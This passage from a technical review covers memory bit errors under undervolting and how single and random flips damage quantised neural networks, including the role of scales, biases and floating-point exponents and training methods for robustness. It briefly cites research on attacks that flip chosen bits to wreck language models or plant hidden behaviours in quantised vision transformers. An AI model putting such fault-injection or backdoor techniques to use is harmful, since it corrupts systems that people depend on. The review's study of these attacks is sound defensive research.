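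In Model 0 the bit error rate is p = P × F. A memory in which 1% of cells always fail and one in which 2% fail half the time both have p = 1%, although the errors are much less predictable in the second. In Model 3,

p = P × (F₁ × share of stored 1s + F₀ × share of stored 0s).

For each module, Koppula and colleagues choose the model that, with its best parameters, makes the observed errors most probable. If two models fit almost equally well, they prefer Model 0, partly because it runs 1.3 times faster.

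Model 0, the uniform model, fitted best for three modules, one from each major vendor. Koppula and colleagues ran LeNet, a small image classifier, on the real modules at reduced voltage and at reduced activation time, and then with simulated errors from Model 0. LeNet's accuracy was very similar with real and simulated errors. This supports Model 0 only indirectly, because two different patterns of errors can reduce a small network's accuracy by the same amount.

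The result also seems to conflict with the clusters that Chang and colleagues found, and with the undervolted FPGAs, for which a uniform model predicted accuracy badly. For DRAM, the voltage range probably explains the difference. Chang and colleagues saw errors cluster just below Vmin and spread more widely at lower voltages. EDEN is designed for much higher error rates. One of its modules, rated at 1.35 V, had an error rate of up to 1% at 1.10 V and up to 5% at 1.00 V. With that many errors, most regions of the memory contain some, so a uniform model is a better approximation.

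EDEN also depends on the errors staying in the same cells. Koppula and colleagues found them stable over days of continuous operation, as long as the temperature stayed within 5 °C of its value during profiling. They recommend building a new error model when the temperature changes and periodically as the memory ages.

### High-bandwidth memory

Large models mostly run from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stacked form of DRAM. In *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured the memory power of three NVIDIA H200 GPUs and found an average of up to 248 W per GPU, about 35% of each GPU's 700 W budget. They did not study faults, but power use this high makes undervolting the memory attractive.

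The main evidence on faults in high-bandwidth memory is an older study, *Understanding Power Consumption and Reliability of High-Bandwidth Memory with Voltage Underscaling* (2021), by Nabavi Larimi, Cristal Kestelman and colleagues. They used an FPGA board with two 4 GB stacks rated at 1.2 V, and lowered the stacks' voltage in steps of 10 millivolts. They repeated each test 130 times at about 35 °C.

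The memory had no errors down to 0.98 V, about 18% below its rated voltage. The first bit flips appeared at 0.97 V, and their number grew exponentially as the voltage fell, until nearly every bit was faulty at 0.84 V. Below 0.81 V the memory stopped responding, and it worked again only after a full power-down and restart.

Lowering the supply voltage from 1.2 V to 0.98 V cut the stacks' power use by a factor of 1.5, as expected if power scales with the square of voltage ((1.2 / 0.98)² ≈ 1.5). At 0.85 V the expected factor was 2.0, but the measured factor was 2.3. Nabavi Larimi and colleagues attribute the difference to cells stuck at 0 or 1, which no longer charge and discharge and so reduced the active capacitance by 14%.

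These may not be the same faults as in the DDR3L modules. Nabavi Larimi and colleagues blame timing violations but did not test whether longer waits would remove the errors. More time would not obviously help a permanently stuck cell.

The faults were again unevenly distributed. Each stack has 16 pseudo-channels, which are 256 MB sections that work independently. At 0.95 V, seven of the board's 32 sections had no faults, while a few were much more fault-prone than the rest. The two stacks had the same Vmin, but below it one had a 13% lower fault rate on average. Two stacks on a single board are a small sample, so they give little evidence of how much HBM varies between manufacturers or generations.

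There appear to be few, if any, public measurements of errors below the specified voltage for DDR5 and LPDDR5, the current main memory of many servers and phones. In normal use, the core of an LPDDR5 chip runs at 1.05 V at high frequencies and 0.9 V at low ones, according to Synopsys' *Key Features Designers Should Know About LPDDR5*. A 2025 announcement of the LPDDR6 standard, carried by Business Wire, describes a similar mode that lowers one supply during low-frequency operation. These modes are part of the specification, so the memory should work correctly in them and they don't count as undervolting here, but they may use up some of the margin that undervolting relied on in older chips. *Enabling Efficient and Scalable DRAM Read Disturbance Mitigation via New Experimental Insights* (2024) tests 272 DDR4 chips at reduced voltage, but on the separate wordline supply and mainly to study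 the effect on Rowhammer.

### Where the uniform model breaks down

The uniform model assumes that every bit fails independently with the same probability. The assumption of independence is most clearly wrong within a single word of memory. A DDR3L module sends data in beats of 64 bits, enough for eight 8-bit weights. If bits failed independently at p = 1%, beats with one wrong bit would outnumber beats with three or more by about 13 to 1. At p = 0.01%, the ratio would be about 150,000 to 1. Chang and colleagues instead found that very few beats had only one or two wrong bits, and most faulty beats had three or more. Low-voltage errors in this memory are therefore likely to damage several neighbouring weights at once, and SECDED, which repairs only one wrong bit per word, would correct few of them.

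Errors are also not equally likely at every position, so the layout of the weights matters. In Koppula and colleagues' set-up, the most significant bits of many weights share a bitline, so one bad bitline can damage all of those bits. Of the four error models, the bitline model caused the earliest and steepest losses of accuracy in ResNet101, a larger image classifier. The wordline model did the most damage to the 4-bit version, because a bad row holds more 4-bit weights than 8-bit ones. (The error models' parameters in this test came from a module with too short an activation wait, not from an undervolted one.) Koppula and colleagues also retrained ResNet101 to tolerate errors. Training with an error model that matched the memory raised more than tenfold the error rate at which the network still reached 89% accuracy, while training with a poorly matched one hardly helped.

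The evidence is mixed on whether flips favour one direction. Chang and colleagues compared three data patterns at various voltages and concluded that the pattern had no consistent effect. However, five of their 13 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about one at most. The stored data therefore seems to matter sometimes, but not predictably. Their usual procedure stores each pattern next to its inverse. If they used it here, every run contained about as many 0s as 1s, and the tests would not have revealed a general bias towards one direction.

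Other studies did find a bias. Koppula and colleagues report that 1-to-0 flips are more likely at reduced voltage and 0-to-1 flips at reduced activation time. In the HBM stacks, 0-to-1 flips were 21% more common on average, although the first flips to appear were 1-to-0. Equal probabilities are a reasonable default for an unknown chip, but a particular chip may well be biased.

The value of p depends on the timings as well as the voltage. The same module at the same voltage can have many errors with a 10-nanosecond wait and none with a longer one, so a curve of error rate against voltage means little without the timings.

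The uniform model is still common. *RangeGuard* (2026), which proposes a form of error correction for neural networks, simulates DRAM errors by flipping bits uniformly across all positions of 16-bit floating-point numbers. *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories with Permutation Invariance Enabled Selective (PIES)* flips bits of stored weights at random, at rates of up to 10%. At such rates, an even spread may be a fair approximation. The uniform model is least accurate just below Vmin, where an operator who wanted to save energy but keep errors few would most likely run the memory.

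## What one flipped bit does to a quantised network

A flipped bit does the same damage whether a weak memory cell or an attacker caused the flip. The size of the error depends on how the model encodes the number containing that bit.

### The arithmetic of a flip

Engineers number the bits of an integer from 0, starting with the lowest. Bit k is worth 2^k, so flipping it changes the weight by

error = scale × 2^k.

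In two's complement, the top bit of an 8-bit integer is worth −128. It is also the sign bit, because it is 1 in every negative number. Flipping it moves the weight by 128 times the quantisation scale, downwards if the weight was zero or positive and upwards if it was negative.

In a layer whose weights lie between −0.5 and 0.5, symmetric 8-bit quantisation uses a scale of 0.5/127, or about 0.0039. A weight of about 0.1 becomes the integer 25, which is 00011001 in binary.

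| Flipped bit | Stored integer | Weight | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 0.098 | 0 |
| 0 | 24 | 0.094 | −0.004 |
| 3 | 17 | 0.067 | −0.031 |
| 6 | 89 | 0.350 | +0.252 |
| 7 (sign) | −103 | −0.406 | −0.504 |

No bit flip can take an 8-bit integer weight outside the range from −128 to 127. *TFL* (2026), a paper on attacking language models, gives this limit as a reason 8-bit integer models usually take more flips to damage.

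The limit is still loose. Rounding a weight to the nearest integer shifts it by at most half a step, while flipping its sign bit shifts it by 256 times as much. As Stutz and colleagues point out, rounding errors are also fixed once training ends, so a network can learn to compensate for them during training, but not for a bit that flips later.

Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, derive the expected squared error that random bit errors cause in an integer weight with B bits. When p is small, it is approximately

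p × scale² × (4^B − 1) / 3.

The last factor, (4^B − 1) / 3, is the sum of the squared bit values, 1 + 4 + 16 and so on. For 8 bits it is 21,845. The sign bit contributes 16,384 of that, or three quarters, and the four lowest bits together contribute 85, or 0.4%. About half of all random flips in 8-bit weights land in those four bits and are therefore almost harmless.

By expected squared error, 4-bit weights are slightly worse than 8-bit weights covering the same range, because their larger steps outweigh the decrease in 4^B. Between −0.5 and 0.5, the 4-bit scale is 0.5/7 and the expected squared error is 0.43p, against 0.34p for 8 bits. A single random flip is also more likely to hit the sign bit, which is one bit in four instead of one in eight. Bacellar and colleagues, by contrast, conclude from the decrease in 4^B that lower precision makes a network more resilient.

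A neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products, often hundreds or thousands of them. A flipped bit in one weight changes one of those products, and therefore the sum, by the weight's error times its input. The flip has no effect on an example where that input is zero. Zero inputs are common in networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero.

### Range, coding and outliers

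Under symmetric quantisation, the largest weight in a group determines the scale for the whole group. If the layer in the example had a single weight of 2.0, its scale would be four times as large, and flipping the sign bit of any weight in the layer would change that weight by about 2. A single outlier therefore increases the error that a flip causes in every other weight.

The same thing happens across layers when a network uses one scale throughout. Stutz and colleagues found that the first and last layers usually have much wider ranges than the others. In an image classifier with 8-bit weights, they compared a single range for the whole network with a separate range for each layer. The two versions were about equally accurate without bit errors. With random bit errors at p = 0.05%, the single-range version misclassified 86% of the test images, while the per-layer version misclassified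 5.5%.

Stutz and colleagues made networks more robust by clipping the weights to a narrow range during training. They attribute the gain to redundancy. A network that cannot use a few large weights has to spread its computation over many, so each one matters less. Narrowing the range does not help by itself, because if every weight in a layer shrinks by half, the errors shrink by half too and the relative errors stay the same.

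Stutz and colleagues also tried ranges that are not centred on zero, storing the weights as signed and then as unsigned integers. At p = 0.5%, the signed version had a test error of 41% and the unsigned version 17%. The size of a single flip cannot explain this gap, because the top bit is worth 128 steps in both codings. They argue that a sign bit has little meaning when zero is not in the middle of the range. Part of the gap may also come from comparing two separately trained networks.

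The way weights are coded matters when a memory's faults favour one direction. The top bit of a positive weight is 0 in two's complement but 1 in an unsigned code whose midpoint represents zero. A cell that can only flip from 0 to 1 can therefore corrupt that bit in two's complement but not in the unsigned code. The reverse holds for negative weights.

### Why floating point is more fragile

The common 16-bit floating-point format, FP16, has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits, which hold the digits. It represents a weight of 0.1 as roughly 1.6 × 2⁻⁴. The format adds 15 to the exponent before storing it, so −4 becomes 11, or 01011 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 16 to the exponent, which changes the weight to 1.6 × 2¹², or about 6,550. The worst flip in the 8-bit integer version of this weight changed it by about 0.5.

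BF16, another 16-bit format, has eight exponent bits and only seven mantissa bits. Flipping its top exponent bit turns 0.1 into about 3.4 × 10³⁷. *TFL* notes that the result can also be infinite. This happens to a stored 1.0 because the flip sets all its exponent bits to 1, the pattern reserved for infinity and "not a number". Other values between 1 and 2 become "not a number", which spreads through any sum that includes it.

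In general, flipping exponent bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 2 to the power 2^j, and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the value by the same factor. *RangeGuard* describes this growth as double-exponential and points out that the direction of the flip matters a great deal. When a flip shrinks a weight, the network loses at most that weight's contribution. Any value smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in its top exponent bit, so almost every weight in an ordinary network is one 0-to-1 flip away from an enormous value.

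Most other flips are mild. Even flipping every mantissa bit changes the value by less than its own size. Of the 16 possible single-bit flips in 0.1 stored as FP16, only two more than double the weight.

*From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026) shows the same contrast in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator with 16-bit weights. The paper uses a score in decibels to measure how closely the images match those of the fault-free model, with higher scores meaning a closer match. At a fault rate of one word in a hundred, faults in the low mantissa bits left the score near 27 dB, while faults in the sign and exponent bits brought it below 10 dB.

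Quantisation removes this failure mode from the weights it covers. Abumandour and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on VGG16, an image classifier. Its 32-bit floating-point version had many parameters where flipping the top exponent bit was damaging, and its 8-bit version had none.

### The parameters that stay at high precision

Stutz and colleagues quantise every parameter in their networks, including biases and normalisation parameters. Most deployed models keep biases and normalisation parameters at higher precision, and a flipped bit in one of them can change its value far more than a flipped bit in a weight would.

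A layer that computes only with integers multiplies 8-bit weights by 8-bit inputs and adds the products in a 32-bit accumulator. The layer adds its bias, a 32-bit integer, directly to this sum, so the bias uses the accumulator's scale, which is the weight scale times the input scale.

Suppose the weights have the scale from the earlier example, and the layer's inputs and outputs both run from 0 to 6 in 255 steps. The bias scale is then about 0.000093, and a bias of 0.1 becomes an integer of about 1,080. This integer fits in 11 of the 32 bits, but the others are also in memory and can flip. A flip in bit 13 or higher changes the bias by more than flipping the sign bit changes a weight. A flip in bit 16 or higher changes the bias by more than 6, the full range of the layer's output.

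For half of the bits in this bias, a single flip can therefore push a whole channel of the layer to or near one end of its range on nearly every input. The layer clips values outside that range, but this only holds the channel at the limit.

Abumandour and colleagues compared bit flips in bias tensors and quantised tensors across six convolutional networks with 8-bit weights and 22,600 to 23.5 million parameters. Five of the networks classify images and one recognises spoken commands. For each parameter tensor, the team flipped one random bit, recorded the squared change in the network's output scores, and averaged the result over 200 trials. A flip in the median bias tensor caused 65 to 12,000 times the squared change of a flip in the median quantised tensor, depending on the network. Taking the square root gives a factor of about 8 to 110.

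The effect on accuracy was just as uneven. In ResNet18, an image classifier that is 95.9% accurate when intact, a single random flip in a high-precision tensor lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, compared with 0 for a flip in a quantised tensor. The high-precision flips also changed a median of 54% of the network's intermediate values by more than 10%, compared with 1% for the quantised flips.

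The 32-bit tensors hold few of the model's bits, so a quantised network can look robust in tests with random errors. In the six networks, the 8-bit tensors hold between 90.3% and 99.8% of the parameter bits, so nearly all flips scattered evenly over the model land in them. The speech network, DS-CNN, is the most exposed, with 9.7% of its bits in 32-bit tensors. Storing the weights in fewer bits does not remove the problem, because the biases stay at 32 bits and become a larger share of the model's bits.

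Abumandour and colleagues ran the same comparison on the language models Llama 3.2, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Phi-4-Mini, which had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Flips in the high-precision tensors again did substantially more damage than flips in the quantised ones. Ruining the language models generally took more high-precision flips than ruining the convolutional networks, because the language models' high-precision tensors are in floating point. In a 32-bit floating-point number, 23 of the bits belong to the mantissa, so most random flips are mild, whereas at least half of those in the integer bias above are severe.

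Some quantised weights are vulnerable even though the median loss is 0. *SBFA* (2025) searches language models for the single most damaging flip, and reports that one flip can bring accuracy close to zero in both BF16 and 8-bit integer versions. When the search also includes the tensors that an 8-bit model keeps in floating point, one flip is typically enough to cause the greatest loss the search can achieve. Abumandour and colleagues also saw occasional damaging flips in quantised weights. Finding such flips requires a search, whereas flipping a random bit in a high-precision tensor is often damaging.

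### One scale, many weights

Every quantised weight also depends on a scale that the model stores in memory. A flipped bit in the scale changes every weight that shares it.

Bacellar and colleagues explain why a shared error is worse than separate errors of the same size. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, all equal to 1. A sign flip that shifts one weight by 128 steps makes the neuron's sum wrong by 128 steps. If all 1,000 weights were wrong by 128 steps in random directions, the errors would partly cancel, leaving a total error of about 4,000 steps. If a flip in the zero point shifts every weight by 128 steps in the same direction, the total error is 128,000 steps. A flip in the scale multiplies the whole sum instead, and the factor can be enormous if the scale is a floating-point number.

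In *One Flip Away from Chaos*, Gongye and Fei (2024) say they were the first to identify scales as single points of failure. They edited the saved file of a small digit classifier one bit at a time and ran each version on a commercial FPGA accelerator with 10,000 test images. One flip in a scale could reduce the network to random guessing. They expect the same of almost any quantised model, because accelerators with integer scales and processors with floating-point scales are both vulnerable to a flip in the top bit.

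Between a fifth and a quarter of the bits in the file caused a crash, a frozen device or a serious loss of accuracy when flipped. This share would probably be much lower in a large model, because the file was only 5.8 KB and contained instructions and settings as well as parameters.

Scales are an efficient target for attackers. In *Your Scale Factors are My Weapon*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) planted hidden behaviours in quantised vision transformers, a type of image classifier, by flipping bits in the scales. They needed 8 to 20 times fewer flips than the best earlier method.

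Bacellar and colleagues call flips in shared parameters rare, which is true when each layer has one scale. In a layer of a million 8-bit weights, a 32-bit scale and an 8-bit zero point make up about five of every million bits. The formats now common for language models store a scale for every 16 or 32 weights, which makes a flip in a scale more than ten thousand times as likely.

Two such formats come from the GGUF file format. According to *Module quant_std*, the documentation of a software library, Q8_0 and Q4_0 store weights in 8 and 4 bits respectively, with one FP16 scale for every 32 weights. *Simulation of Custom-Precision OCP MX Block Floating-Point Formats and Arithmetic* (2026) describes MXFP4, part of an industry standard, which stores weights as 4-bit floating-point numbers in blocks of 32 with a scale that must be a power of two. *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of number formats,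 compares MXFP4 with NVIDIA's NVFP4, which uses the same 4-bit elements in blocks of 16 and a finer scale with four exponent bits and three mantissa bits.

| Format | Weights per scale | Scale | Share of bits in block scales | Largest factor from one flip in a scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 32 | 16-bit floating point | 5.9% | 65,536 |
| Q4_0 | 32 | 16-bit floating point | 11.1% | 65,536 |
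| MXFP4 | 32 | 8-bit power of two | 5.9% | 2¹²⁸ |
| NVFP4 | 16 | 8-bit floating point | 11.1% | 256 |

The last two columns follow from the layouts of the formats. (The factors leave out the very smallest floating-point values, which have a special code.)

Every bit of an MXFP4 scale is an exponent bit, so any flip changes the scale by at least a factor of two. A block whose largest weight is 0.5 has a scale of 2⁻³, stored as 124, or 01111100. Flipping either of the two lowest bits makes all 32 weights two or four times as large. Flipping any of the next five shrinks them to a sixteenth or less, which nearly erases the block. Flipping the top bit, which has to go from 0 to 1, multiplies them by 2¹²⁸. Flips in the elements are much less harmful because an element cannot exceed 6 times the scale, which bounds the error much as in an integer.

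NVFP4 limits the damage to a block unless the flip hits the global scale. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes this second scale, which the hardware also keeps in memory and applies during multiplication. A flip in one of its high exponent bits would rescale a whole tensor. Random errors would very rarely cause such a flip, because all the blocks in a tensor share one global scale.

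Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested a similar design, in which each block of numbers shares one exponent, in *From Characterization to Microarchitecture*. They injected faults into a detailed hardware model of an accelerator and used a software simulator for the language models. In on-chip memories and buffers, faults in the exponents caused most of the failures, and faults in the mantissas rarely caused any. In the arithmetic circuits, faults in the high mantissa bits were dangerous too. Protecting only the exponents may therefore be nearly enough for stored weights, but not for the whole accelerator.

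Some newer compression schemes spread a fault much further. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) counts the weights that one selected flip changes in a single matrix of Llama 3 8B. The flip changes 1 weight without quantisation, 70 with the common quantisation method AWQ, and 8 with SeedLM, which stores seeds for a pseudo-random generator in place of the weights. In two other schemes, simulated faults carried over into later blocks, changing 44% of the matrix with S-Quant and nearly 100% with Seed-Q. These counts do not measure how wrong each weight becomes.

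Block scales may also explain why accuracy fell to the level of random guessing in as many as 12.5% of runs when Abumandour and colleagues flipped up to 64 random bits anywhere in a language model. Flips in the high-precision tensors can hardly be the cause, because those tensors hold less than 0.04% of the bits, and 64 random flips would hit them in fewer than 3% of runs. But the models were in Q8_0, where one bit in 272 is the top exponent bit of a scale, and 64 random flips would hit at least one such bit in about 21% of runs. The paper counts the scales as part of the quantised tensors, so its results cannot confirm this explanation. They do suggest that a random flip in a quantised tensor is less safe in a block format than the integer weights alone would lead one to expect.

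## How much random bit error a network tolerates

A single random bit flip in an 8-bit weight usually does little harm, but undervolted memory can corrupt hundreds of thousands of a network's bits at once. The bit error rate a network can tolerate depends on its number format, how it was trained, and whether the errors fall in the same places as they did during training.

Stutz and colleagues ran the most thorough experiments, training image classifiers to tolerate bit errors in their weights. Their main test uses a network with 5.5 million weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, where random guessing is wrong 90% of the time. At a bit error rate of p = 1%, 13.5% of 64-bit memory words contain two or more errors, which SECDED cannot repair.

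### The error model against the measured faults

In symbols, the random error model described earlier compares a random number uᵢⱼ between 0 and 1 with p for bit j of weight i, and replaces the stored bit vᵢⱼ by

v′ᵢⱼ = 1 − vᵢⱼ if uᵢⱼ ≤ p, and vᵢⱼ otherwise.

If each bit flips with probability p, a network of W weights with m bits each has p × m × W flipped bits on average, or about 440,000 for the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network at p = 1%. One fixed set of random numbers represents one chip, and Stutz and colleagues average their results over 50 simulated chips. When they repeated one test with a million simulated chips, the average error changed only from 32.05% to 31.97%.

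The model makes three assumptions about memory, and the measurements described earlier support them to different degrees.

| Assumption | Measurements that agree | Measurements that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Every bit is equally likely to fail | Faults on one 14 nm chip looked random | Faults on another lined up along columns, and faults in FPGAs and DRAM cluster |
| A cell that fails at one voltage also fails at lower ones | 14 nm SRAM and FPGA memory | None of the SRAM measurements |
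| Flips to 0 and to 1 are equally likely | The first 14 nm chip, roughly | Flips to 1 were four to five times as common on two other 14 nm chips |

The model also produces more wrong bits than the same number of real weak cells would. But it spreads them too evenly, which can make them less harmful than real errors.

Errors at p = 1% are large compared with the weights. Stutz and colleagues measured a signal-to-noise ratio of −0.65 decibels, so the squared errors sum to about 16% more than the squared weights. The ratio was 33.6 decibels for the rounding errors of 8-bit quantisation alone.

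### Robust quantisation

Giving each layer its own range and using unsigned integers for ranges not centred on zero, both described earlier, make a network more tolerant of bit errors. Stutz and colleagues add a third method, rounding each weight to the nearest integer, whereas common software drops the fraction when it converts a number to an integer.

Rounding hardly changes the accuracy of a network without bit errors, so a test without them would have missed the problem. At 8 bits and p = 0.5%, rounding lowered the test error from 17.0% to 11.3%. The effect was much larger at 4 bits. Without rounding, the network had an error of 5.8% in perfect memory but did no better than guessing at p = 0.05%. With rounding, its error at that rate was 5.75%. Stutz and colleagues argue that a network learns to compensate for dropped fractions during training, and that bit errors then magnify the inaccuracy,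 but this describes the result more than it explains it.

### Why clipping helps

Weight clipping keeps every weight between −w and w during training, where w is some small limit. This makes a network spread its computation over many weights, as described earlier.

Suppose a neuron has 100 inputs, all equal to 1, and must output 10. It could use ten weights of 1 and ninety of 0. Flipping the top bit of any of the 100 weights would change the output by about 1, or 10%. If no weight may exceed 0.1, the neuron has to use all 100 weights at 0.1, and the same flip changes the output by about 0.1, or 1%.

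A classifier computes a score for each class. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, keeps falling as the gap between the correct class's score and the others widens, so training pushes the network towards large outputs. With small weights, the network can produce wide gaps only by adding up many contributions.

Two experiments support this explanation. In the first, Stutz and colleagues used label smoothing, which trains the network towards 90% confidence in the correct class instead of 100% and so does less to encourage wide gaps. With weights clipped at 0.15, this raised the test error at p = 1% from 13.1% to 29.4%. In the second, they tested whether a narrower range helps by itself. They shrank the weights of an unclipped network to the range of a clipped one, using an architecture whose decisions do not depend on the overall scale of its weights. The error at p = 1% stayed at about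 35%, while the network clipped during training had an error of 16%.

Clipping too tightly reduces accuracy. At p = 1%, the error fell from 32.1% without clipping to 8.9% with a limit of 0.1 and 7.2% with a limit of 0.05. At a limit of 0.025 it rose to 8.2%, and the error in perfect memory rose from 4.3% without clipping to 7.1%. At that limit the network could no longer produce confident outputs.

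### Training with random errors

The third measure exposes the network to bit errors during training. In each step, the software clips and quantises the weights and computes how they should change. It then flips random bits in a copy of the quantised weights and repeats the calculation with that copy. It applies both sets of changes to the clean weights, which it keeps in floating point. Each step uses new random errors, so the network cannot adapt to errors in particular positions.

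Stutz and colleagues start injecting errors only after the network has learned something, because errors from the beginning can prevent it from learning at all. The extra calculations roughly tripled their training time, but using the trained network requires no additional computation.

The table gives the CIFAR-10 test error that Stutz and colleagues reported at several bit error rates. The networks in the last two rows have a separate clipping limit for each layer.

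| Network | No bit errors | p = 0.5% | p = 1% | p = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, robust quantisation only | 4.32% | 11.28% | 32.05% | 68.65% |
| 8-bit, with clipping at 0.1 | 4.82% | 6.95% | 8.93% | 12.22% |
| 8-bit, with clipping at 0.1 and random errors | 4.90% | 6.36% | 7.41% | 8.65% |
| 8-bit, with per-layer clipping and random errors | 4.62% | 5.62% | 6.36% | 7.02% |
| 4-bit, with per-layer clipping and random errors | 4.83% | 5.95% | 6.65% | 7.48% |

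Clipping accounts for most of the improvement, and training with random bit errors is a poor substitute for it. A network trained at a bit error rate of p = 1%, with weights allowed up to 1, had an error of 14.9% at that rate and 7.4% even in memory without bit errors.

With all three measures, Stutz and colleagues could save about 20% of the energy at 8 bits while losing less than 0.8 percentage points of accuracy, and about 30% at 4 bits while losing less than 2 points. The 4-bit accuracy loss appears to be relative to an error-free 4-bit network. At p = 1%, where the saving is about 30%, the 4-bit network in the table is 1.8 points worse than that baseline and 2.3 points worse than an ordinary 8-bit network. The energy savings are per SRAM access, relative to operation at Vmin. They therefore exclude savings from using up the guardband or storing half as many bits, and they do not apply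 to the energy use of the whole chip.

### Harder tasks and other stored values

CIFAR-10 is an easy task by current standards. For handwritten digits, which are easier still, Stutz and colleagues trained a 2-bit network with only 0.9% error at p = 12.5%. For CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, p = 0.1% added more than three percentage points of error even with clipping and error training. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, Stutz and colleagues found that p = 0.001% added more than seven percentage points to the error of a network with ordinary quantisation.

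Tolerance also depends on how the network normalises its values. Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using averages collected during training. At p = 0.5%, a network with batch normalisation had an error of 52.5%, against 11.3% for one that normalises each image separately. Stutz and colleagues suspect that the stored averages no longer suit a network with corrupted weights. When they computed the averages from the current batch of images instead, the error dropped to 9.6%.

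An accelerator's SRAM also holds input images and activations, the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer. Both were much more sensitive to bit errors than the weights were. In a network with per-layer clipping, bit errors at p = 0.5% gave a test error of 6.2% when they affected only the weights, 22.8% for only the inputs and 21.6% for only the activations. Training with bit errors in all three helped, but it raised the test error in perfect memory to 9.2%. The 20% and 30% savings therefore apply to a chip that undervolts only the memory holding its weights.

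### Training around one chip's faults

Kim and colleagues instead measured the faults of a particular chip and trained the network with exactly those faults, a method called MATIC. They could do this because a chip's faults mostly stay in place.

Their method represents the faults as two masks for each weight. The OR mask forces a bit to 1 where the memory cell always returns 1, and the AND mask forces a bit to 0 where the cell always returns 0. Before each calculation, the training software applies both to the quantised weight:

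weight used = OR mask **or** (AND mask **and** quantised weight).

Suppose training would set a weight to 25, or 00011001, but the cell for bit 6 always returns 1. The OR mask is 01000000, so the chip uses 89 instead. This weight can only take values from −64 to −1 or from 64 to 127. The training software measures the resulting error and adjusts the other weights to compensate.

The software also keeps the fraction that quantisation removes from each weight and adds it back at the next update. Most training corrections are smaller than one integer step, so rounding would otherwise erase them before they could accumulate.

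Kim and colleagues tested the trained networks on their chip, whose memory is rated at 0.9 V. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

| Task | 0.9 V | 0.50 V, untreated | 0.50 V, adapted | 0.46 V, untreated | 0.46 V, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising digits | 9.4% | 70.7% | 13.0% | 84.0% | 15.6% |
| Detecting faces | 12.5% | 33.6% | 15.6% | 47.7% | 15.8% |

The digit network had only 3,520 connection weights and still worked at 0.50 V, where about 14% of the bits in balanced data would be wrong. The digit network of Stutz and colleagues, which had about a million weights, tolerated a similar rate of random errors and misclassified far fewer digits without using any information about the faults. A fault map may therefore be most useful for very small networks, which have little redundancy.

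Running the memory at 0.50 V instead of 0.9 V, with everything else unchanged, cut the chip's energy per clock cycle by a factor of 2.5. Most of that saving does not depend on tolerating errors, because the memory has none until the voltage drops to 0.53 V. Dynamic energy scales with the square of the voltage, so going from 0.53 V to 0.50 V saves only another 11% of the memory's dynamic energy.

### When the fault pattern changes

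A network trained on one fixed pattern of bit errors tolerates that pattern much better than others. Stutz and colleagues trained a network with weights clipped at 0.15 on a single simulated pattern at a bit error rate of p = 2.5%. Its test error was 7.41% with that pattern and 61.59% with random patterns at the same rate.

A network with the same clipping but no bit-error training had an error of 61.20% in that test, so learning one pattern of bit errors gave the network essentially no protection against others. The best network trained with random bit errors had an error of about 8%.

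A network trained to give correct answers with certain memory faults present can become less accurate when a higher voltage removes some of them, even though no new faults appear. Stutz and colleagues showed this using faults measured on two of their 14 nm chips, including only errors that recurred on every access.

| Network | Error at the trained rate | Error at a lower rate, on the same chip |
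|---|---|---|
| Chip 1, trained at p = 1.22% | 7.2% | 9.5% at p = 0.39% |
| Chip 2, trained at p = 0.63% | 10.8% | 85.8% at p = 0.1% |
| Chip 2, trained at p = 0.63% with clipping | 8.7% | 12.0% at p = 0.1% |

On chip 2, raising the voltage would have reduced a usable network's accuracy to little better than guessing, but clipping prevented most of that loss.

These results are consistent with MATIC's, because the MATIC chip adjusts its voltage as the temperature changes to keep the same cells failing. Koppula and colleagues, who also trained networks for particular memory modules, raised the error rate gradually during training, which exposes the network to the milder patterns as well.

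### Random training on real chips

Networks trained with uniformly random bit errors might fail on real chips, where faults are not uniform. Stutz and colleagues tested this using faults measured on three 14 nm chips, and averaged the results over different starting positions for the weights in memory.

| Chip and error rate | Robust quantisation only | With clipping at 0.05 | With clipping and random errors |
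|---|---|---|---|
| Chip 1, p ≈ 0.86% | 23.6% | 7.2% | 7.0% |
| Chip 1, p ≈ 2.75% | 89.8% | 10.5% | 9.4% |
| Chip 2, p ≈ 1.08% | 74.0% | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| Chip 3, p ≈ 0.6% | 80.5% | 11.9% | 12.4% |

Chip 1, whose faults look random, behaves much as the uniform model predicts. On chip 2, whose faults line up along columns, the network with robust quantisation alone had an error of 74%, while the uniform model gives 32% at nearly the same bit error rate. The gap was larger on chip 3, where the error was 80%, compared with 11% for uniform bit errors at p = 0.5%.

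The memory layout helps explain why faulty columns are so harmful. The fault maps are 128 bits wide, so each row holds sixteen 8-bit weights, and each column holds the same bit of every sixteenth weight. A column that failed completely would corrupt only 0.8% of the bits, but if it held top bits, one weight in sixteen would have the largest error a single bit can cause. Uniform errors at the same rate would hit the top bit of fewer than one weight in a hundred.

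The network trained with clipping and random bit errors had an error rate of 9.0% on chip 2, compared with 7.0% under uniform bit errors at p = 1%. Stutz and colleagues reduced the error rate on chip 2 to 7.3% with per-layer clipping. The uniform model is therefore good enough for training a robust network. It is much less reliable for predicting how an ordinary network will behave on a particular chip, as results from undervolted FPGAs also showed.

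### Language models in floating point

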